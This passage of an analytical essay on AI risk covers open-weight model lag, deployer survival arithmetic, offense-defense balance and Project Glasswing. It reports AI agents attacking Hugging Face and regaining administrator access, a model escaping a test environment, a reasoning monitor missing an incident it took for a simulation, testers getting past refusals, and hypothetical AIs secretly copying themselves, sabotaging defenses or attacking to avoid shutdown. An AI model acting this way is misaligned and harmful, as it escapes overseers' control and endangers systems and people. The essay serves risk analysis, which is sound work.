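Some of that evidence is encouraging. When Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 percent of runs, while two newer models did so in about 30 percent. New software that blocks dangerous actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. Another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the incident as a simulation based on that reasoning. Anthropic had also tested Mythos 5 before release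 and had not discovered that it would behave this badly.

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators agreed in a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and added that it might be the last one we get.

The way the attack ended is not very reassuring about containment. METR found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs stopped on 12 July, and the investigators don't know why so many stopped at once. Hugging Face was replacing stolen credentials in response to the attack, but OpenAI didn't yet know that its agents were involved. The agents had left some of their means of access in OpenAI's systems, and on 19 July agents running a different model found these and used them to regain administrator access.

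## Open-weight models and the number of developers who must succeed

When OpenAI found another version of the model behind the Hugging Face attack still in use, it could shut that version down because it controlled the computers running it. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download, run and retrain the model, and nobody can recall it.

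Developers who release a model's weights permanently lose the ability to monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. If somebody finds a way around a safeguard, the developer can't fix the copies already in circulation. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, comes with the weights, but users can often reverse it easily by retraining the model.

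When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of the hacking tasks, UK AISI's testers got past the refusals by trying a few more times. In July, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to break into systems.

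"Anyone" is a slight exaggeration for the largest models. Kimi K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when compressed. That is far too much for a home computer, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. But a company or a well-funded criminal group could rent enough hardware to run it. The licence lets people modify and redistribute the model, and its main conditions are commercial, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A criminal would presumably ignore those conditions.

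### How far open models lag behind

Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged the world's best models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not clearly better. The lag was the time since that date. To compare models, it used its Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, and recalculated the index many times from random resamples of those scores. It counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leading model in at least 5 percent of the resamples. This standard is generous, and the lag grows to six months if the open model's estimated score must be higher than the older model's.

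AISI tested only hacking. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as a closed model released nearly seven months before it. AISI therefore estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for the open models it tested in 2025. It warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results. It also could not say whether open models would soon match the large jumps that two closed models had made in April.

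Z.ai published a stronger model, GLM-5.3, in August. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it six to seven months behind the best closed models on hacking. By early December the leading open-weight models were Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published in early November, and Ergo, which Amazon (2026) released on 1 December. In Amazon's own tests, Kimi was ahead on several public benchmarks and Ergo was ahead on a private set of tasks from Amazon's businesses.

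Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, measures an open-weight model's lag behind closed models by counting the days between the release of its weights and the release of the first closed model that scored as well on a fixed index. HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that his results range from about two to six months.

| Who measured it | What they compared | Lag |
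|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, best open model on each day | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, Ergo | 175 days |

The short lags probably understate how far open models trail closed ones. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at improving public scores. A forum post, *How far behind are open models*, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Amazon's figures are consistent with this. On DeepSWE, a public programming benchmark, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 percent and Anthropic's closed Claude Opus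 5.5 scored 71.3 percent. On Amazon's private tasks, Kimi scored 58.6 and Opus 85.3. All these methods also measure the lag from a closed model's release, although its developer may have been using it for months before then.

### What the lag means for a single decisive project

On the one-attempt reading, the leader has to stop everyone else before they make their own critical tries. If open-weight models were still as far behind at that level of capability as they are now, anyone with enough hardware could download a comparable system perhaps two to seven months after the leader released its own. That is near the bottom of Yudkowsky's range of three months to two years for how long AGI would stay in a few hands.

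The leader could gain time by keeping its system secret, or lose time if a closed competitor caught up first. But the open release would lower *c*, the leader's chance of preventing later attempts. Before the release, the leader might only have to stop half a dozen companies, and a government could help by ordering them to stop. Afterwards, the leader would have to find every copy or control the hardware capable of running one. Milder methods would then be less useful, leaving something more like Yudkowsky's GPU-burning machines.

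How much a leader could do in those months depends on how fast AI is improving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. It estimates that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months and that closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months. At those rates, closed models can do tasks about 1.74 times as long as open ones can, which is hardly a decisive strategic advantage. If AI research sped up so much that task length doubled every month, the same lag would mean tasks about 21 times as long. So someone who expects sudden jumps, as Yudkowsky does, can accept the measured lag and still think the leader would have time to act.

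In *Import AI 465*, Jack Clark (2026) read AISI's study as showing that the "controllable frontier" was losing its lead over models that spread freely. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which keeps its weights private, so he was writing about competitors. The lead may lengthen again if companies stop releasing the weights of their best models. In November, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba had withheld the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model and that a Chinese government proposal could restrict overseas use of "world-leading" models. An open-weight model at the dangerous level will exist only if somebody pays to train one and chooses to release its weights.

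### A hundred deployers

The every-attempt reading appears to make open weights disastrous, because each organization that runs a model becomes another deployer that has to succeed. In the earlier example where everyone has a 90 percent chance, the leader stops nobody and the world contains nine failures in ten, survival with ten others was 0.81. With 100 it is

0.9 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.1)¹⁰⁰ = 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33

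With ten times as many deployers, the world would have to contain 99 of every 100 failures to get back to 0.81, so containment could fail only a tenth as often.

Open models may also make each attempt cheaper. AISI estimates that one long run against its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro is a much weaker attacker, but somebody could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

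However, 100 deployers usually do not make 100 independent attempts. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, demand overwhelmed its computers within three days and the company stopped taking new subscribers. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, explains that publishing the weights would let other organizations host the model. More hosts would mean more copies of the same model, and every unmodified copy would have the same strengths and faults from Moonshot's training.

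Suppose all 100 deployers run the same published model without changing it. The model has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned, in which case all the copies are. Even if nobody could contain a fault in 100 places at once, the chance of survival would be 0.81, the same as for ten developers who all succeed or fail together. If defenders could find the fault and stop every copy nine times in ten, the chance of survival would be 0.89.

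Retraining can turn a copy into a new attempt. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 after much more reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of work. It came out about three months after K3. Since K3's weights were already public, another company with enough money could have done something similar and introduced its own faults. The next table treats each heavy retraining as an independent attempt, though models with the same origin would probably still share some faults. It assumes that defenders have a 90% chance of containing any given fault, whether shared or individual.

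| What the 100 deployers do | Chance of survival |
|---|---|
| All 100 make independent attempts | 0.33 |
| 80 run the same model unchanged and 20 retrain it heavily | 0.73 |
| 95 run it unchanged and 5 retrain it heavily | 0.85 |
| All 100 run it unchanged | 0.89 |

The relevant number is how many organizations can train or substantially retrain a system at the dangerous level, which is far smaller than the number of users. Hugging Face now hosts more than three million public models, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source*, but hardly any are near the frontier. Mozilla's examples include a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language and a phone app that helps East African farmers diagnose sick cassava plants, and running models like these does not count as a critical try.

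Deliberate misuse is different, because even a perfectly faithful copy may do what a malicious user wants. But malicious users pose far more risk than the average user. If 100,000 ordinary users each had a one in ten million chance of causing an uncontained catastrophe, their combined risk would be about 1 percent. A single reckless group with a 5 percent chance would pose five times that risk. The developer of a closed model can ban such a group if it notices them, but the publisher of an open model can't.

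The shared fault also has a drawback, because copies of one model might react to the same event in the same way, which is how Carlsmith's correlation advantages arise. Kimi K3 broke out of an AISI test environment, although Ding and Anderson say it didn't then attack other companies' websites. If a tendency in the model caused the breakout, every unmodified copy has that tendency. Moonshot can release a better version but can't make anyone install it. Open release therefore has less effect on the number of independent attempts than the simple calculation suggests, and more effect on whether a known fault can still be corrected.

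### Safeguards that might survive retraining

Since users can undo refusal training, some developers have tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed hacking data before it published the weights. In principle, this is harder to undo than refusal training, because someone who retrains the model has to teach it the missing skill rather than just get it to use a skill it already has.

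The restrictions had a modest effect. On a difficult set of hacking problems that Moonshot uses internally, the released model solved 81 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a version without the restrictions. Colville noted in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that the released model was still only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important hacking benchmark. These figures describe the model as Moonshot released it. A lasting safeguard must also keep determined users from restoring the lost ability, and the figures don't show how much of it they could restore.

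Hacking skill may be particularly hard to remove because it overlaps so much with programming, which customers want. Yudkowsky's argument about red and blue cars applies here, since a model that can repair software has probably learned a good deal about how to break it. Removing knowledge might work better for a subject that fewer customers need, such as how to make a particular pathogen more dangerous. It would do less against misalignment, because a system with bad aims could look up or work out what its developer removed.

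AISI concludes that no current approach guarantees the safety of open-weight models, though several together could reduce the risk.

Misuse is already happening. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organizations in 14 countries. Mozilla publishes security fixes for its Firefox browser before users receive them, and in a test, Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Each attack needed only one click from the victim. The test harmed nobody, but it shows that a model months behind the frontier can still produce attacks before people install the updates that would stop them.

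None of this was close to a critical try. In the UK AISI and CAISI tests, Kimi K3 completed the attack on the simulated company network, which had no defenders, in one of ten attempts. In the same tests, models tried to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best closed models gained full control with about 20 of the flaws, and Kimi K3 did so with none.

### The case for publishing the weights

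Openness also has benefits that the survival model should count. Independent researchers can examine an open model's internals without asking its developer, and AISI says some of its safety research depends on this access. If researchers find a fault that several developers share, *q* rises for all of those developers. Users can also run an open model privately, without worrying that a company will change it or switch it off.

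Open-weight models also help defenders. Hugging Face used one, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself while OpenAI's agents were attacking it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. In the example with 100 independent deployers, Delangue would be right on balance if openness made uncontained failures at least ten times rarer. One successful defence is weak evidence for an improvement that large, but a much smaller one would be enough if most of the deployers run copies. The section "Using AI to contain AI that goes wrong" covers the alternative of giving defenders early access to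 closed models.

Another argument for open weights is that they spread power. If only two or three companies have the strongest systems, a faulty system or an ambitious chief executive at one of them may face no serious opposition. Carlsmith wants the rest of the world to stay strong enough to stop any single AI, and open weights are one way to spread that strength. Mozilla makes a similar argument from the history of web browsers, saying that an open community kept one company from owning the main way onto the web. Dean Ball of OpenAI, however, thinks a world dominated by open-weight models would be a "dystopian hellscape". Mozilla and Ball both have an interest in the outcome. Open weights also spread power unevenly, since the organizations with the most computers can run the most copies.

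The strongest defence of a particular release is usually that its marginal risk is low, meaning it adds little danger beyond what people can already do with existing models, search engines and textbooks. Marginal risk is the right thing for a developer to assess. Blocking a model achieves little if criminals can download an equally good one, and the number of countries in CrowdStrike's report doesn't show how many of the attacks would have failed without DeepSeek.

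Moonshot's figures illustrate the test. On Moonshot's internal hacking problems, a version of DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1 Flash scored 85.7 percent. The unrestricted Kimi K3.1 Pro would therefore have added about 5 points to what was already available, and the released version added nothing. On ExploitBench, the released Kimi scored 74.7 and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4, which looks like a real addition. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100, but it is a misleading comparison because OpenAI can restrict what Astra does for customers and can cut them off.

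The difficulty with marginal risk is that every release permanently raises the baseline for the next one. If each new model makes an attacker only 5 percent more effective than the last, 20 releases make the attacker about 2.7 times as effective. This matters most near the dangerous level, because the first open-weight system capable of a critical try might be only slightly stronger than its predecessor and could pass the same test that all the earlier ones passed.

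## Using AI to contain AI that goes wrong

A dangerous open-weight model, like any other failure by a developer, would be fatal only if nobody could contain its effects. In the survival model, *d* is the chance of containing a later failure. If *d* is zero, every developer has to succeed. As *d* approaches 1, later developers' failures matter less and less, and people could survive even with dozens of careless laboratories.

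Other AI systems would probably have to do much of the work of containing an AI that goes wrong, because it might hack, plan and copy itself faster than people could follow. Whether they would succeed depends on the offense-defense balance, which is how much easier or harder it is to attack than to defend with comparable resources. If attacking is much easier, ten well-behaved AIs may not be able to stop one bad one.

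### Why one rogue AI might beat many good ones

After the IRA failed to kill Margaret Thatcher with a bomb in Brighton in 1984, it said that it had to be lucky only once, while she would have to be lucky always. People who defend computers are in her position, since an intruder needs only one way in.

Byrnes, the alignment researcher who questioned Yudkowsky's reasoning about single tries, asked in an October 2022 post what it would take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs. In his introduction to brain-like AGI, he lists advantages that such an AGI would have over a good one. The out-of-control AGI could steal resources, lie to people and institutions, and cause wars, pandemics or blackouts. It also wouldn't have to get people with different aims to agree before it acted.

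*AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (otto.barten and Martin, 2025) gives a longer version of this argument. It describes a hypothetical contest between an AI trying to take over and an equally capable AI that does what its operators want. Courts can punish the operators, so the defending AI has to obey the law. The attacker can spread to any server it can break into and hire people with stolen money.

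How much the law restricts a defending AI depends on who runs it. A private security company can protect its clients' computers but can do little outside them. The police have wider powers, but only after somebody breaks a law, and only in their own territory. An army can act abroad, at the risk of starting a war. An AI that gained power purely by persuading people might never give a police AI grounds to intervene. Some owners might want their AI to take over, and would refuse to let anyone stop it.

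These limits are probably less rigid than they sound, because governments can change the law in an emergency. Defenders also have advantages, including legal access to money, staff and communication channels, and help from the authorities. The law would hinder defenders most at the beginning, when an attack still looks like ordinary business and would be easiest to stop.

Defenders often rely on several imperfect layers of protection, so that one catches what another misses. Three independent layers that each miss 30 percent of attacks would together miss less than 3 percent. But this works only if the attacker has to get through all of them, and a pathogen doesn't have to get past a firewall. This leads otto.barten and Martin to what they call the single domain theorem: if attackers can win in just one domain, and winning there is enough for a takeover, the whole defense fails. This is nearly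 true by definition. The hard part is finding out which domains would be enough, which they say is unclear.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how the theorem affects *d*. It assumes that a misaligned AI tries to take over by four routes (hacking, biology, persuasion and physical force), that any one of them would be enough, and that the defenses succeed or fail independently. The last column again assumes a leader and ten other developers who each have a 90 percent chance of success, and that the leader stops nobody.

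| Chance that each defense holds | *d* | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent on all four routes | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 50 percent in biology, 99 percent on the others | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| The same, but with perfect defense against hacking | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| The same as the second row, but with 75 percent in biology | 0.73 | 0.68 |

Perfect software would achieve almost nothing here, while a mediocre improvement in biology would help a great deal. Otto.barten and Martin also rate biology as strongly favoring attackers. They rate software as moderately favoring attackers, and the balance in persuasion and physical defense as unclear or dependent on circumstances. They call these ratings speculative and have no measurements to support them, but the rating for biology is plausible, because an attacker has to release a pathogen only once, while defenders have to detect it, design a treatment,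 manufacture it and get it to billions of people.

They also tell a more hopeful story about a fictional logistics AI called LogiCore-7, which passes its alignment tests and then secretly copies itself into other companies' systems. Security software detects odd network traffic, a separate monitor detects unusual use of computing power, and a crisis center connects the two warnings and has the AI shut down. Everyone in the story responds sensibly to the alarms, but when OpenAI's staff traced a real alarm to the ExploitGym tests in June 2026, they let the tests continue.

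### Why a large attack is hard to hide

The IRA's arithmetic can also favor defenders. An intruder who has to take many steps must avoid notice at every one, which security specialists sometimes call the attacker's dilemma. If defenders have a 5 percent chance of noticing each step, they have a 40 percent chance of noticing a ten-step attack and an 81 percent chance of noticing a 32-step attack. Taking over the world would presumably require far more steps, and perhaps human accomplices who could reveal the plan.

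A good chance of detection can also deter an attacker. If success would gain it *G*, failure would cost it *L*, and defenders catch it with probability *p*, the attack is worth attempting only when

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*

When *p* is 0.81, success has to be worth more than about four times what the attacker would lose by failing.

This deters only an attacker with something to lose. As otto.barten and Martin point out, an AI that expects its developer to shut it down or replace it has a reason to attack even if it will probably fail. An AI with a hidden copy elsewhere would lose little by failing once. Defenders also have to respond quickly once they notice an attack, since OpenAI's agents gained administrator access at Hugging Face within hours.

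Seth Herd, who writes about alignment, raised a broader objection in a comment to otto.barten and Martin. He thinks defenses like theirs could work against AGI but not against a superintelligence able to invent truly superhuman strategies. He expects such defenses to add between months and years of safety, which might still be crucial. In the long run, he thinks probably only nonproliferation or a takeover by someone benevolent would work.

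His objection also applies to the attacker's dilemma, which assumes that defenders can recognize an attack, watch the places where it is happening, and survive long enough to respond. A superintelligence might build its factories underground or in space, or use a weapon nobody had imagined. Defenders might then notice the attack only after it had succeeded. Detection therefore works better against AIs about as capable as people than against later generations.

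If so, *d* would fall as AI improved. Suppose the world had a 90 percent chance of containing the first of the ten other developers' failures, and that chance fell evenly to zero by the tenth. The chance of survival would be 51 percent, compared with 81 percent if the chance of containment stayed at 90 percent.

### Armor for the sheep

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and several others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. In its bad ending, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in 2030. It lets them infect almost everyone, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones to kill the survivors.

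Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wrote an essay replying to AI 2027, which Kokotajlo (2025) reposted with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin complains that the scenario gives the leading AI godlike powers while leaving everyone else's defenses roughly as they are now. Yet in the same scenario, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install sensors and air filters in buildings.

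He prefers defenses that "armor the sheep", making targets harder to hurt whoever attacks them, to ones that "hunt down all the wolves". The second approach usually means that one dominant power watches everybody, and a misaligned AI could seize that machinery and use it to attack. The same danger applies to a pivotal act that leaves machines policing the world's chips.

Buterin guesses that better air quality could cut transmission of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate testing and quarantine by a factor of 3, and a stronger immune response by a factor of 1.5. Together these would reduce transmission 18-fold. That would stop even measles from spreading, since a person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity.

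The factors are guesses, and a designed pathogen might spread much better than measles. Buterin also leaves out mosquito-sized killer drones and mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which our immune systems might not recognize. He admits that a biological war against an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did. But he thinks a high chance of partial failure might deter an AI that already had a comfortable position in the world.

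Buterin is more confident about software. He expects developers eventually to run the best bug-finding AI on their code before releasing it, leaving little for attackers to find. His evidence that bugs are becoming rarer is weak, since it is a trend line from an AI-written survey, but his argument doesn't really depend on it. He would protect people from manipulation by giving them an AI that runs on their own devices and acts in their interests.

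Kokotajlo agrees that armor is better when people have the choice. But societies control murder by catching murderers, since they can't give everyone body armor. He also concedes that real events would probably be messier than his scenario.

Kokotajlo's main objection is that nobody trustworthy would be left to make the armor. In *AI 2027*, the leading companies' AIs are all misaligned, so the second-strongest AI won't help, and by 2028 those companies have absorbed or crushed most of their competitors. Kokotajlo thinks an aligned AI six months behind the leader would probably lose, and that the precautions needed to align an AI would set a company back by more than three months. He adds that armor isn't enough to win a war. France's power grid might withstand superintelligent hackers, but France would still have to defeat the robot army built by the AIs that control the American and Chinese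 economies.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who took part in the discussion, thought a six-month lag would matter much less if the attacker needed years to build its factories and weapons. He also said Buterin's view implies that people should be much happier about a world where only one laboratory solves alignment. This is the opposite of the every-attempt reading, because one success could be enough, as when several teams try to deflect an asteroid. The successful laboratory would need to be close to the most advanced developers and have enough time and cooperation to spread its defenses widely.

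Another commenter, Abram Demski, pointed out that misaligned AIs would be doing most of the work on defenses in such a world, and could do a poor job on any that threatened their plans. Davidson suggested that a company could check for this by asking its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, getting a separate list from human experts, and becoming suspicious if the AI had missed a good one. Kokotajlo doubted that this would settle anything. He said experts could easily list good governance reforms that OpenAI isn't making, and nobody treats the omission as proof that OpenAI is evil. Davidson's test would probably catch crude sabotage, but it would be less useful once people could no longer tell which ideas were good.

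If defensive AI naturally stays ahead, Yudkowsky asked, where is the AI that talks people out of delusions other chatbots have encouraged, and why didn't anyone build it before the problem appeared? He has a point, since a defense protects nobody until someone builds it. In software, though, AI companies have recently tried to equip defenders first.

### Early access for people who fix software

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing after its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. IT Brew's *CSA warns IT pros to prepare for ‘flood of vulnerabilities’* (2026) recounts that one flaw was a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its secure design. Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to about 50 organizations, including Apple, Google,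 Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar.

By 22 May, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one release of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier release with an older Claude model.

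In June, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect over 100 million people. In August, the company let business customers have their code scanned by a successor, Claude Mythos 5. The customers received the results but had no direct access to the model, according to *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (The Next Web, 2026). Anthropic also promised $35 million in credits for work on open-source security.

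Finding flaws was the easy part. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on volunteers. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 as serious. Outside experts, with some help from Anthropic, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and confirmed that about 91 percent were real flaws and 62 percent were serious.

By 22 May, Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had fixed 75, or 14 percent. Another 827 confirmed flaws were still unreported. Several maintainers said they were overwhelmed, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic puts the average repair time at two weeks, but this presumably counts only flaws already repaired, which would make it too low.

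Businesses repaired their own code much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They could change the code themselves, while open-source reports had to go through outside reviewers and busy volunteers. More staff might therefore have helped more than a better model.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported in November that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck had kept his own count. By then, Anthropic's public record listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls this "a staggering failure". Between 8 September and 2 November, findings grew by 11,813 and fixes by 15.

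The comparison is too harsh. Anthropic (2026) defines a candidate on its dashboard as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produces, before anyone checks it. The 37,966 findings seem to be candidates, since the figure continues the May total of 23,019. If so, most were guesses that no maintainer had yet seen. Garrity himself found 442 published flaws that he could attribute to Anthropic, twice the number of fixes in the record. The record also leaves out partners' work on their own products, and Mozilla alone fixed more than 217 flaws.

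VulnCheck also misreads the number of duplicates, which rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in the same two months. Anthropic uses "duplicate" for a finding that matches another of its own findings, and says it stopped counting many reports because they were duplicates. The increase is therefore more a sign of messy records than of other people finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, which is how Garrity interprets it.

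Even so, 15 fixes in eight weeks is very few. In October, Anthropic launched a scanning service that leaves maintainers to check the reports. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 reports that had become public, confirmed six as minor, and had not yet assessed the other nine.

### Whether the head start was long enough

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models similar to its Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, but OpenAI already had one. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4 percent of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The Decoder noted that GPT-5.5 was available to the public in ChatGPT while Anthropic still restricted Mythos Preview. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5 to refuse malicious requests,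 but in six hours AISI's testers developed a way around every refusal they tried. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI couldn't confirm how well the final version worked.

AISI also tested the models on its 32-step attack on a simulated company network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the first version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next-best model at the time, and was the first model to finish the attack.

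| Model | Who could use it | Completed attacks in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, tested in April | Selected organizations | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | The public | 2 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version tested in May | Selected organizations | 6 |
| Kimi K3, tested in July | Anyone with the hardware | 1 |

Ten attempts each aren't many. If two equally good models completed nine of their 20 attempts between them, their scores would differ by three or more over a third of the time. But AISI reported that the newer Mythos Preview also completed three of ten attacks on a second network, which controls industrial equipment and which no model had beaten before.

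Defenders had a head start of weeks over attackers willing to work around GPT-5.5's safeguards. About three months passed before an open-weight model first completed the attack. Software developers usually have 90 days to fix a flaw before its finder publishes the details, so people were still working through the first reports when similar tools became available.

Releasing a fix doesn't end the danger either. Jim Reavis, head of the industry group Cloud Security Alliance, says in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* that a patch gives attackers a "complete blueprint" for attacking everybody who hasn't installed it. Epoch AI's test attacks on Firefox worked this way. The alliance warned in April that attackers would gain more than defenders in the near term, because companies had designed their repair procedures for a slower pace.

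Anthropic expects defenders to gain the advantage eventually, once developers can catch most flaws before release. This is consistent with the warning, because the world already runs on a huge amount of old, faulty code that attackers can search as soon as they have the tools. Even if new code were much safer, people would still be vulnerable during the years when they relied on both.

So far, VulnCheck knows of real attacks using only two of the 442 flaws Anthropic found. The danger may have been smaller than Anthropic suggested, or the early warnings may have let defenders fix flaws before criminals discovered them.

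Defenders may have to search the same code again with every new generation of AI models. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI restricted access to the model's full cyber abilities. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of 226 difficult hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A program in which Mythos Preview found no flaws in April might still contain some that a model like Astra could find.

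### What repaired software leaves open

Project Glasswing is good evidence that AI can find flaws faster than people repair them. It provides much less evidence about *d*, because nobody in the project was fighting an AI. In the nearest example, a bank used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a human criminal had broken into a customer's email account.

AISI's network doesn't measure containment either. It has no active defenders, and the model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI says it therefore can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. The institute plans to build networks with live monitoring and defenders who respond. Results from those networks would bear more directly on the question.

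The method may also be hard to copy in other domains. A software company can test a fix and send it to millions of computers overnight, but a new vaccine takes months of trials and manufacturing. otto.barten and Martin suggest vaccines that spread from person to person, but they doubt whether the law or the public would accept them. Early access might still help biologists design detectors and treatments, though they would need a much longer lead than Glasswing's partners had.

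Once a misaligned AI has spread across the world's computers, the remaining options are grim. In *Import AI 436*, Clark describes a study by the American research institute RAND of three ways to fight back. One is to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys electronics on the ground. Covering the mainland United States with strong pulses would take 50 to 100 detonations, and the loss of power, health care and food supplies would kill enormous numbers of people.

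Shutting down the internet might hurt people more than the AI, which could set up its own routes through systems it controlled. RAND also suggests releasing programs that would compete with the rogue AI for computers or hunt it down. Clark thinks such programs would have to be so capable that building or running them would require an aligned superintelligence. The study concludes that current technical tools may not work, and that people must avoid ever needing them.

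Containment is therefore far more likely to succeed before an AI spreads. That favors preparations such as secure software, monitored laboratories and protected DNA suppliers over plans for a counterattack.

### The defender has to be aligned too

An AI strong enough to stop a superintelligence may also be strong enough to take over. If so, running it is another critical try that has to succeed. In the case Carlsmith calls a coordination advantage, the defending AIs might also act together against people.

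In the example with a leader, ten other developers and no containment, the chance of survival was 0.31. A defensive AI that could contain nine failures in ten, but had a 10 percent chance of being misaligned and killing everybody, would raise the chance of survival to 0.73. It would be worth running as long as its chance of being safe was above about 39 percent.

If the ten other developers were much more careful, each with a 99 percent chance of success, the same defender would slightly reduce the chance of survival, from 0.81 to 0.80. Using a dangerous defender makes sense only when the other developers pose a greater danger.

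The added risk disappears if the leader's own aligned system does the defending, because the model already includes that attempt. The risk returns whenever the defender needs an upgrade to keep up with newer AIs. The calculation also leaves out correlated failure, which would make the defender most likely to fail just when people needed it.

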